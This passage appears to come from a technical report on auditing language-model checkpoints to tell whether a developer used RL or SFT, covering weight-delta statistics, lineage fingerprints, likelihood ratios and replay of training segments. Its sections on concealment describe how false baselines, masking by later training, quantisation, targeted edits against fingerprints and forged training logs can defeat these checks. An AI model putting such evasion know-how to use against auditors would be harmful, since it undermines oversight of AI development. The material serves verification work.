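Rows from one family share a base model, training code and usually a range of learning rates. Adjacent rows also share a checkpoint, since the SFT model is the end of one pair and the start of the next. Ten checkpoints from a single RL run are closer to one independent case than to ten. The three families are also related. OLMo 2 follows Tulu 3's post-training recipe, and its largest model used an updated version, Tulu 3.1, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page. If the test works on all three, it may be detecting features specific to Ai2's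 RL training.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If n rows are spread evenly over families of m rows each, and ρ is the correlation between the test's errors within a family, the set is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. For 40 rows in three families, m is about 13. With ρ = 0.1 the set is worth 18 cases, with ρ = 0.5 it is worth fewer than six, and with ρ = 1 it is worth three. The examiner can't estimate ρ well from three families, so the cautious course is to count families.

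*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how a pattern across three model families can mislead. The study first used twelve checkpoints from three families, and all three base models invented fewer citations when asked to give sources. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, and the new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, invented more when asked.

Rotating the held-out family does not remove the problem. Tsatsos tested probes on eight groups of prompts, holding out one group at a time, and warns that any two rounds shared six of their seven training groups. The results were therefore correlated, and the usual confidence intervals were too narrow by an unknown amount. Reruns have the same limit, because comparing the same few runs in more pairs does not add evidence, as the activation comparisons showed.

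### The rule of three

Suppose a test makes no errors on n independent cases. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 20 cases, it gives 15%; the exact figure is 13.9%. A test that got all 20 right could therefore be wrong about one time in seven.

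| Independent cases, all correct | Error rate that is still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |

One error in 20 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 14% to about 22%. False alarms and misses also need separate counts, because testing 20 RL models doesn't measure how often the test would wrongly classify an SFT model as RL-trained. To show that both error rates are below 5%, an examiner needs at least 59 independent RL models and 59 independent SFT models. If each model family counts as one case, the public models provide far fewer than that.

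### Has anyone trained a classifier?

No published study appears to have trained a classifier to tell RL from SFT by weight deltas and reported its accuracy on held-out model families. The closest study, Paul's *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026), used 38 LoRA adapters for one Llama model with 3 billion weights. Ten were trained with SFT on good answers. Fourteen were trained with DPO on reversed preferences, so that the model learned to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. Another ten were made by writing a direction from the model's activations straight into the weights, without training, and four were left over from earlier work.

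Paul's classifier used the size, singular values and directions of each delta. On 11 test adapters, it separated the SFT adapters from the altered ones with an AUC of 1.00. An error rate of 24% would remain plausible even if the 11 adapters were independent, and they all shared a base model. The SFT and DPO adapters also differed in whether they learned good or bad answers, so the classifier may have detected that difference rather than the training method.

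The result also failed to carry over to another method. Paul trained a classifier to separate DPO adapters from SFT ones and applied it to the adapters made without training. The classifier scored all of them as healthier than every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. An RL test calibrated only on GRPO could fail just as completely on another algorithm.

Nobody has trained the classifier an examiner needs, and one likely reason is a lack of data. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes collections of more than a million networks, but the large collections hold mostly small image networks and similar models, not language models labelled by post-training method.

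The adapters from Nikolich and colleagues are perhaps the best starting point. Six of their eight methods trained on the same set of solutions, written by a DeepSeek model. SFT on all the solutions and SFT on only the correct ones gave nearly the same delta, with a cosine of 0.98. GRPO on the model's own answers gave a delta almost perpendicular to the SFT one, with a cosine of 0.025, and about a tenth as long. Nikolich and colleagues describe the learning rates as equal, but they list one millionth for this GRPO run and five millionths for the main SFT runs. In their sweep, a tenfold higher rate made the SFT delta about three times as long, so the fivefold gap would account for roughly a factor of two in length. The GRPO run was also shorter, at 600 steps against 1,000. Some of the remaining difference could be a real difference between RL and SFT, but the evidence comes from only one GRPO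 run.

The same experiments show that a classifier trained on directions from a single seed could learn to recognise the seed instead of the training method. The deltas of two SFT runs that differed only in their random seed had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, because LoRA starts one of its two matrices at random. The deltas of different SFT methods with the same seed were far more alike. The main output directions still agreed across seeds, with a cosine of 0.99, so they would be safer to use. GRPO and DAPO, the two methods that trained on the model's own answers, had a cosine of −0.16, which suggests that there is no single RL direction to look for.

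### Gaps in the public record

Agentic RL is the largest gap in the table, where most of the RL rewards a single answer to a problem in mathematics, code or instruction following. For agents, the examiner has to rely mainly on finished models from separate groups, such as the three that Yuan and colleagues merged. These differ widely in how many weights training changed, so three are too few to show what is typical. Wu and colleagues describe these agents' updates as dense, like those of SFT models.

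Large models are also scarce. In the table, only Tulu 3 includes models with more than 32 billion weights. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is larger, and its weights from before and after RL are public, but Piskorz and colleagues found that DeepSeek had not disclosed the learning rate. Calibration is therefore weakest for the models that regulators care about most.

Few SFT runs use the learning rates usual in RL, although these are the most likely to cause false alarms. The best SFT runs in *PaperScorer* (2026), which trains models to predict whether a conference will accept a paper, used a learning rate of 1e-6. Nikolich and colleagues went down to 5e-7, but only with LoRA on the attention layers, so their adapters can't be used to calibrate a count of unchanged weights after full-parameter training.

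On-policy distillation has hardly been studied more widely. Most of the available evidence comes from the seven pairs that Yu and colleagues measured, several of which start from Qwen models. Piskorz and colleagues trained many more students and later trained 24 of them with RLVR, but all 24 came from one Llama model with 1 billion weights and used the same RL seed.

An examiner with a moderate budget could fill some of these gaps. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* repeated the SFT, DPO and RLVR stages of a small OLMo 2 model using pinned versions of the data. For a model of the same size, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* reports that GRPO took several days and SFT a few hours. The most useful new set of models would come from repeating the matched-learning-rate experiment proposed earlier on several small base models from different developers, with on-policy distillation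 added. If the budget allows only 20 runs of each method, running each method once on 20 base models would be far more informative than running it with ten seeds on each of two base models.

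## How the tests hold up under later changes and concealment

A calibrated test still assumes that the file came straight out of training. Developers often compress or convert a model before release, or train it further, and these ordinary steps can erase the traces of RL or produce similar ones. Lineage tests still work after most of these steps, but measurements of how a model was trained are much more easily disrupted.

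### Quantisation

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits, usually eight or four, so that the model takes up less memory. The 8-bit format FP8, in its usual version, has three mantissa bits where bf16 has seven, so its values lie 16 times as far apart. This can push a count of unchanged weights in either direction:

- If the examiner compares an FP8 file with a bf16 reference, only about one weight in sixteen will match. An exact copy of the reference would seem to have 6% of its weights unchanged, which looks like ordinary SFT.
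- If the examiner rounds both files to FP8, changes disappear. Suppose SFT moved a weight near 0.02 by 0.0001, enough to reach the next bf16 value. FP8 rounding hides that step about fifteen times in sixteen, so the SFT model would look sparser than most RL models.

Quantisation also damages the direction of the delta. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 with SFT to answer in a distinctive style, then quantised it to FP8. The cosine between the deltas before and after quantisation was only 0.24 to 0.26. If rounding errors are unrelated to the training, a cosine of 0.24 means that the error was about four times as long as the delta. The problem would be worse for DeepScaleR, because RL changed its weights by only 0.07% of their size, while FP8 rounding changes them by roughly 2.4%.

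Some quantisation methods rescale the weights before rounding them. Yu, Tang and colleagues treat the delta as undefined after two of these methods, SmoothQuant and AWQ, because the stored weights are no longer on the same scale as the reference.

Behaviour survives quantisation better, at least in larger models. In *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 base models with GRPO on mathematics and quantised the results to 8 and 4 bits. RL raised the average score of the model with 8 billion weights from 0.473 to 0.594, and the quantised versions still scored 0.574 to 0.583, keeping 83 to 91% of the gain. The quantised versions of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, kept only about 40%.

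An examiner who has only a quantised file should check each tensor's format, because developers often quantise only part of a model. According to *What Broke & Why*, the FP8 release of Qwen3.5 quantises only the routed experts, the alternative subnetworks that the model switches between. The attention layers remain in bf16, so the examiner can still count their unchanged weights.

### Pruning and format conversion

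Lineage scores are much less sensitive to this kind of processing. The table combines robustness tests by Chen, Shang and Liu with He and colleagues' tests of their own fingerprint. Pruning here means setting the smallest weights to zero or removing whole layers. A dash means the researchers did not report the test.

| Change | Trace | Subspace alignment | He and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
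| 8-bit quantisation | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.911 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 1.000 | 0.357 | 0.926 |
| Pruning 20% of the weights | 1.000 | 0.679 | – |
| Pruning 50% of the weights | – | – | 1.000 |
| Removing 6 of 32 layers | – | – | 0.920 |
| Merging a DPO and a PPO model | 1.000 | 0.965 | – |
| Offline distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.999 | 0.401 | 0.985 |

Trace hardly changes, and every score in the last column is far above the 0.229 that He and colleagues found for the closest unrelated pair. Subspace alignment, the only one of the three measures that might indicate training method, can't distinguish 4-bit quantisation from large-scale distillation, so an examiner who didn't know that the weights had been stored at 4 bits could mistake rounding for heavy training.

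In the last column, 8-bit quantisation scores lower than 4-bit quantisation, although 8-bit quantisation should disturb a model less. Something besides rounding may have affected the comparison.

Pruning also biases the count of unchanged weights, even if the examiner leaves out the pruned weights, which are recognisable because they are exactly zero. This is because pruning removes the smallest weights, where RL changes are easiest to see. In DeepScaleR, about two thirds of the smallest tenth of weights had changed. If someone pruned that tenth, the share of unchanged weights would rise from 78% of all weights to about 83% of those left.

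Converting a model to another file format doesn't undermine the tests if the examiner knows what the converter did. Bin Adil and Aamir found that the converter for GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, reorders the rows of the query and key matrices in Llama-type models. After they reversed this, a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. Their tool gave no verdict on a 4-bit copy in another format, GPTQ, because it can't read the way GPTQ packs the numbers, but it still ranked the right parent first.

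A cosine of 0.998 is more than enough to establish lineage, but it corresponds to a difference of about 6% of the size of the weights, some 90 times DeepScaleR's RL delta. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that at four bits and below, quantisation noise and light fine-tuning give similar scores. Their tool also mislabelled Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tuned model, as a quantised copy because its cosine with its parent was 0.9998 and the two files used different number formats. DeepScaleR's cosine with R1-Qwen would be even higher, at about 0.9999998.

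### How a later stage hides an earlier one

Suppose a developer trains a model with RL, which changes 22% of the weights, and follows it with SFT that leaves only 10% unchanged. If the two stages change weights independently, the share that neither stage changed is

0.78 × 0.10 = 7.8%.

With SFT alone, the share would have been 10%. Both figures are within the 6 to 15% that Mukherjee and colleagues measured for SFT models, so you can't tell from the count whether the RL stage took place. The order of the stages doesn't change the product.

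The size of the delta is no more helpful. If an RL delta of 0.07% and an SFT delta of 0.83% are perpendicular, their combined length is

√(0.83² + 0.07²) = 0.833%.

RL supplies only 0.7% of the combined delta's energy, so the delta's stable rank and principal directions are nearly the same as those of SFT alone. After a distillation as heavy as the one that produced R1-Qwen, the RL share would be about 0.003%.

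Tulu 3 is a real example with the stages in the opposite order. Measured from the Llama base, its subspace alignment was almost the same after SFT, DPO and RL, so an examiner can't see the final RL stage without subtracting the DPO checkpoint, which Ai2 published, from the final weights.

A second RL stage can make a model look less like it was trained with RL. If each stage leaves 78% of the weights unchanged and the stages change weights independently, only 61% remain unchanged after both, which is below the 65% threshold set earlier. In practice, separate runs tend to change some of the same weights, so the drop would be smaller.

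### RL or reasoning data before the declared base

Masking leaves the RL change in the delta, however small its share. A false baseline removes it altogether. Let B be an early checkpoint, R the change from an RL stage and S the change from later SFT. If the developer declares B + R to be the base model, the examiner computes

(B + R + S) − (B + R) = S.

The RL change cancels exactly. No better measure of rank, direction or sparsity can recover it, because the delta contains only the SFT.

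RL this early is technically possible. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied GRPO to checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of a model with 1 billion weights. On a checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%, although some runs on such early checkpoints failed to improve. Other researchers build RL into pretraining. *RLP* (2025) applies an RL objective to base models and intermediate checkpoints, and *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) lists several methods that run RL on the pretraining text. These papers don't show that a developer has released a checkpoint trained in these ways as an ordinary base model.

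Instruction and reasoning data in base model training, by contrast, are well documented. Ettinger and colleagues list every source in the 100 billion tokens of Olmo 3's mid-training. About 8.3% of the tokens are reasoning traces, many of them written by other companies' models, including Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's o4-mini. Another 6.1% is instruction data, some of it from the set Ai2 used for SFT in Tulu 3. Ai2 included both to prepare the base model for post-training. In its tests, a small set of reasoning data raised scores on a mathematics benchmark by about 14 points over a comparison mix of mathematics and code.

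Developers have done this before and with other models. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the mid-training data for OLMo 2 included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a different model that was mid-trained on the Olmo 3 mix. Its developers averaged three versions of the model, one of which was trained with extra reasoning data.

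Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* states that "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." The company therefore also released TrueBase, a checkpoint taken after 10 trillion tokens and before any instruction data. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base* describes the later, 17-trillion-token checkpoint as coming before any instruction tuning or RL, but lists only TrueBase as free of instruction data. Both descriptions can be true because "instruction tuning" usually means a stage separate from pretraining.

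A base model trained on reasoning traces is a poor control for comparing behaviour, even though that training is not RL. It can already reason at length, so a later RL stage may seem to add little, and a model that has had only SFT may show habits that an examiner associates with RL.

Using an earlier checkpoint as the baseline solves only part of the problem. If the examiner subtracted TrueBase from Trinity-Large-Base, the delta would include any RL done between them, along with 7 trillion more tokens of pretraining that would hide the RL's effect. To avoid both a false baseline and this masking, the examiner needs a series of closely spaced checkpoints that starts before the declared base.

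Using the wrong base model by mistake can have a similar effect. Chen, Shang and Liu measured the UniReason models against Qwen3-14B and found almost no difference between the SFT and RL versions. Huan, Li and colleagues, who trained the models, confirm in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) that the right reference was Qwen3-14B-Base. Their abstract refers only to "Qwen3-14B models", which may explain the mistake. Measured against the right base, the RL version's activations on mathematics problems had shifted less than half as far as those of either SFT version.

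### What an uncooperative developer controls

Most tests of training method depend on facts that only the developer knows for certain.

| What the developer controls | Tests that depend on it | What would reduce the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint is the reference | All weight deltas, activation comparisons and measured gains in skill | A parent model published by another organisation |
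| Precision of the released file | Counts of unchanged weights and overlap with principal weights | The original file from training |
| Learning rate, optimiser and number of steps | Interpretation of sparsity and delta size, and reruns of the declared recipe | Training logs |
| Later training, merging or averaging | Every comparison of only the first and last checkpoints | Checkpoints from between the stages |
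| Prompts and tools used in training | Tests of behaviour | The same access that employees have |

The last row matters because a model can look much weaker with an unfamiliar prompt, as the RL-trained Olmo model did.

Lineage tests depend less on the developer if the suspected parent came from another organisation, because the examiner can download that model independently. In tests, these methods have shown some resistance to quantisation, pruning, merging and long further training, as well as to rearrangements of the weights that leave a model's function unchanged. But He and colleagues found that small changes aimed at their fingerprint lowered a related pair's score to 0.65, while random changes of the same size barely affected it. The targeted changes also made the model about 12% worse at predicting text, by the usual measure. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their method would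 withstand an adversary who has the resources for extensive retraining.

None of the tests for RL described here was designed to withstand deliberate concealment, and their evidence comes from models whose developers had no reason to hide the training method. RL is probably easier to conceal than lineage because it leaves a smaller signal. A model shares nearly its whole weight vector with its parent, so hiding its descent means disguising almost all of its weights. DeepScaleR's RL delta is less than a thousandth the size of that shared portion, and ordinary later training can unintentionally obscure it.

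### False alarms and missed cases

A sparsity test can wrongly flag a model as RL-trained when the developer used SFT at a low learning rate, trained on the model's own filtered answers, or published both checkpoints only in FP8. The test is more likely to miss RL when a later training stage made dense updates or when the baseline is false. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the cases masked by later training, but it would also wrongly flag more honest developers' models, and it would not help with a false baseline.

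False alarms also add up when an examiner makes many comparisons. At a threshold of 0.9, He and colleagues' lineage test missed three of 30 related pairs and wrongly matched four of 90 unrelated ones. At the same false-match rate, an examiner who compared one model with the 37 bases in Bin Adil and Aamir's database would get between one and two false matches on average, even if none of the bases was related.

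Before accusing a developer, an examiner should look for evidence that ordinary processing is unlikely to produce, such as a clear match with a known RL model's delta. Ruling out RL is harder when the developer won't share checkpoints or logs, because a model trained with SFT and no RL can give the same negative result as one whose RL stage was successfully hidden.

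## Combining the evidence on one checkpoint

An examiner who has counted weights, compared activations and looked for a teacher may have half a dozen results, most of which fit more than one kind of training. Forensic scientists have the same difficulty with fibres and footprints. They handle it with the likelihood ratio:

probability of the finding if account A is true / probability of the finding if account B is true.

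The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, recommends a calculated ratio wherever there is enough data. If 80% of RL models show a finding and 2% of ordinary SFT models do, the ratio is 40.

To work out how likely RL is compared with SFT, the examiner multiplies the likelihood ratio by the odds before the finding. If RL was 100 times less likely than SFT to begin with, a ratio of 40 makes the odds 40 to 100, so SFT is still more likely. Forensic scientists call the mistake of reading the ratio itself as the odds the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. The Regulator leaves the wider judgement to the court, because it depends on evidence that the scientist may never see. In an AI audit, the authority that ordered the examination would make that judgement and decide whether the developer broke a rule.

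### A sparse checkpoint

This example and its probabilities are invented. A developer says a checkpoint was trained only with SFT. Lineage tests confirm the base model, 80% of the weights are unchanged, and there is little spectral drift. The examiner considers four explanations and gives each an initial probability of 25%. For each explanation, the examiner multiplies that 25% by the probability of seeing so many unchanged weights if the explanation were true, then divides the result by the sum of all four results.

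| Account | Probability of the count | Chance after the count |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.8 | 32% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.9 | 36% |
| SFT at a low learning rate | 0.8 | 32% |
| Ordinary SFT | 0.02 | Under 1% |

The count has all but removed ordinary SFT and has done nothing to separate RLVR from SFT at a low learning rate.

These percentages depend heavily on which accounts are in the table. Comparing only RLVR with ordinary SFT would put RLVR at 98%. Adding SFT on the model's own filtered answers, at a probability of 0.9, would lower that to 23%. The ratio between any two accounts stays the same whichever others are in the table, which is a good reason to report ratios.

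The 0.02 is also uncertain. None of the ten ordinary SFT models in the pooled counts had more than 65% of its weights unchanged, but zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. At that rate, the ratio of RLVR to ordinary SFT falls from 40 to about 3, and the probability of ordinary SFT is still 9%.

The 0.8 for SFT at a low learning rate may be too high. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) compared SFT and RL at the same learning rate, with one pass over the same amount of data, and SFT changed the weights much more than RL did. If the examiner halves the 0.8, the probability of SFT at a low learning rate drops to 19% and that of RLVR rises to 38%.

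### Adding a teacher's style or a learning rate

Suppose the examiner now finds the style of a known teacher in the checkpoint but not in its immediate parent. SFT on the teacher's answers should usually leave such a trace, and RLVR should not.

On-policy distillation does not always pass on the teacher's style. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher model to reason in Spanish and checked whether its students did the same. Nearly all did, except those trained with reverse KL on text they had generated themselves, which mostly kept answering in English. Many developers use that combination, so the absence of a teacher's style is weak evidence against on-policy distillation.

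With invented probabilities of 0.05, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8 for finding the style, in the order of the table, the results are:

| Account | After the count | Style found | Style not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 32% | 4% | 49% |
| On-policy distillation | 36% | 28% | 41% |
| SFT at a low learning rate | 32% | 66% | 10% |
| Ordinary SFT | Under 1% | 2% | Under 1% |

The style test changes the result a lot because it distinguishes between explanations that the count could not. The 0.8 figure depends on the assumption that the SFT answers came from a teacher the examiner tested. If people wrote them, failing to find a teacher's style would be very weak evidence.

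A declared learning rate can also help, mostly when it weakens the developer's case. *GRADUS* (2026), which trains agents, uses typical rates of 10 millionths for SFT and one millionth for RL. If the developer of the invented checkpoint declares 10 millionths, a long run and a 32-bit master copy, the declaration rules out SFT at a low learning rate. That leaves RLVR at 47%, on-policy distillation at 52% and ordinary SFT at 1%. If the developer declares one millionth, the count fits, but a developer hiding RL would probably declare the same rate, so the ratio for the declaration alone is close to 1.

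The examiner can at least check whether a declared learning rate is possible, because Adam's steps have a maximum size. With the Adam setting that *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* lists for Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2, no step can exceed 1.41 times the learning rate. No weight can therefore move by more than about 0.0006 in 400 steps at a learning rate of one millionth, apart from weight decay and rounding. If a small weight moved by 0.002, the declaration is wrong, whatever the training method was.

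### Why three small numbers count once

The first checkpoint also had little drift, and its delta was presumably short. An examiner would be making a serious error by giving each of the three findings a ratio of 40 against ordinary SFT and multiplying them to get 64,000.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the findings are independent among models trained in the same way, and these findings are correlated. Among the seven on-policy distillations that Yu and colleagues measured, models with more unchanged weights tended to have shorter deltas and less drift. The absolute rank correlations between the three measures range from 0.50 to 0.75. Short steps produce all three results, and drift cannot exceed the relative size of the delta. Once the examiner knows that the weights barely moved, low drift is about equally probable under every account of the training, so its likelihood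 ratio is close to 1.

The Forensic Science Regulator warns about this kind of double-counting when experts combine results. The safest approach is to treat the three measurements as a single finding and calculate the share of known models of each kind that show all three results.

A finding adds more evidence if it doesn't follow from how far the weights moved. The teacher's style is one example, although very light training would presumably leave less of it. Deleting part of the weight delta and retesting the model might provide another. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, this did little harm after SFT but clearly hurt performance after RL. Nobody has calibrated this as a test yet, so an examiner couldn't assign it a likelihood ratio.

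### A dense checkpoint

In a second invented case, the developer again declares SFT only, but just 35% of the weights are unchanged from the confirmed parent. JustRL, which was trained from its parent with RL and no SFT, has almost exactly the same figure. The examiner adds a fifth account, in which the developer used both ordinary SFT and RLVR, and gives each account a starting probability of 20%. The finding is that fewer than 40% of the weights are unchanged.

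| Account | Probability of the count | Chance after the count |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR alone | 0.1 | 5% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.05 | 2% |
| SFT at a low learning rate | 0.1 | 5% |
| Ordinary SFT alone | 0.9 | 43% |
| Ordinary SFT and RLVR | 0.95 | 45% |

The dense delta is strong evidence against RLVR alone. Yet the total chance that the model had RLVR rose from 40% to 50%, because the count also ruled out two accounts without RLVR but not the mixed one. This rise is an artefact of the equal starting chances, not evidence of RL. The ratio between the last two accounts is 1.06, so a dense delta barely helps to decide whether an RL stage came before or after the SFT.

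The value of 0.1 for RLVR alone suits a run of ordinary length. Measurements by Wu and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues suggest that longer runs can leave fewer weights unchanged. If the examiner has reason to suspect that the run lasted thousands of steps, 0.3 would be fairer, and the probability of RLVR alone would then be 13%.

### Screening a thousand models

The prior probability that a model had RL matters most when an authority screens many models at once. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models had RL, and a test detects 80% of RL models and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

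| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 models with RL | 16 | 4 |
| 980 models without RL | 49 | 931 |

Only 16 of the 65 flagged models, or about 25%, were trained with RL, even though a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16. If 500 of the 1,000 models had been trained with RL, the same test would flag 400 of them and 25 of the others, and 94% of the flags would be correct. An authority therefore needs a rough idea of how common RL is among the models it screens. It also needs a reliable false-alarm rate, and there are too few public models to estimate one.

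A second test with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would flag about 13 of the 16 RL models and two or three of the 49 others, so about 84% of the models flagged twice would have had RL. But if the first test counts unchanged weights and the second measures drift, the second will flag most of the same 49 models, and most of the models flagged twice will not have had RL.

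### Wording the finding

The Forensic Science Regulator has a verbal scale for likelihood ratios. A ratio below about 3 does not help to choose between the accounts. From 3 to 10, the finding is "slightly more probable" under one of them, in the tens "more probable", in the hundreds "much more probable", and in the thousands "very much more probable". According to the guidance, a single observation is unlikely to reach the thousands without a large and relevant set of data. If the data are limited, the expert should give only the order of magnitude, and if the probabilities come from experience alone, the expert should say so.

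For a checkpoint, three strengths of wording would cover most cases:

- No help: "80% of the weights are unchanged from the parent. This is about as probable if the developer used SFT at one millionth, as it declares, as if it used RL. The finding does not help to decide between the two."
- Moderate: "In the examiner's judgement, this count is tens of times more probable if the developer used RL than if it used SFT on another model's answers at 10 millionths, as it declares. Only ten comparison models support the second probability, and they do not exclude a ratio as low as 3. SFT at a lower rate would explain the count equally well."
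- Strong: "The delta contains a close match to the RL delta of a named public model. This is hundreds of times more probable if the developer merged or further trained that model than if it never used it."

No count of unchanged weights comes close to supporting the strong wording, which needs a different kind of finding. To support "hundreds", the examiner would have to measure matches on models that cannot contain the public model's delta. All three wordings also need a sentence explaining that the ratio is not the probability that either account is true.

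An examiner should avoid the phrase "consistent with RL", because the finding may be just as consistent with the developer's account. The examiner should also write "I found no sign of RL" rather than "the model had no RL", because only the first describes what the examiner observed.

### What to ask the developer for

Checkpoints saved during training would help in both invented cases. In the dense case, a checkpoint from between the two stages would expose a short RL delta that the SFT had hidden. The examiner also needs the learning-rate schedule. *GRADUS* ran its SFT on a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly over the run. If such a schedule ends at zero, the rate over the last tenth of the steps averages less than 1% of its peak, so SFT alone would produce a very sparse delta at the end of the run.

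The examiner should also ask for the 32-bit master copy of the weights and the optimiser state, meaning Adam's running averages. At Adam's default settings, the longer average loses half its content in about 700 steps, so it contains little information about an early RL stage. The optimiser state is mainly useful for resuming training from a saved checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next one.

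*OVIG* (2026) describes a check of this kind. The developer commits to a chain of saved states that starts at the declared initial checkpoint and ends at the final model, and others replay the steps between neighbouring states. *SciCheck* draws the segments at random after the developer has committed to them, and measures any mismatch relative to how far the segment moved the weights. That last detail matters for RL, whose deltas are so short. If a share s of the segments is false and the examiner replays k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

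1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

If a fifth of the segments contain something other than the declared SFT, 14 replays give a 95% chance of catching it. If only a twentieth do, it takes 59 replays. *SciCheck*'s experiments used networks of at most 500,000 weights, so the cost and the tolerances for a large language model are still unknown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests replaying the segments in a data centre that both sides trust if developers won't hand over their data.

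Rerunning the whole declared recipe is a weaker check, because two runs of the same recipe do not end at the same weights, but it replaces a guess with a measurement. If five reruns of the declared SFT all leave 20 to 30% of the weights unchanged, the 0.8 in the first case should fall to about 0.05, which lowers the probability of the developer's account from 32% to 3%. If the reruns leave 80% unchanged, both the developer's account and RLVR remain plausible.

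*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) requires two things of a training declaration. Running the declared work must produce the claimed result, and producing such a declaration without doing the work must be infeasible in practice. A full rerun that merely reproduces the sparsity meets neither requirement. Replayed segments can meet the first, but the second is harder to meet, since researchers have forged training logs that passed earlier replay checks for less than honest training costs. A replay also begins at the declared starting checkpoint, so it would miss any RL done before that. An examiner who can make only one request should ask for closely spaced checkpoints with their optimiser states, data and batch order, starting as early in pretraining as the developer's records go.
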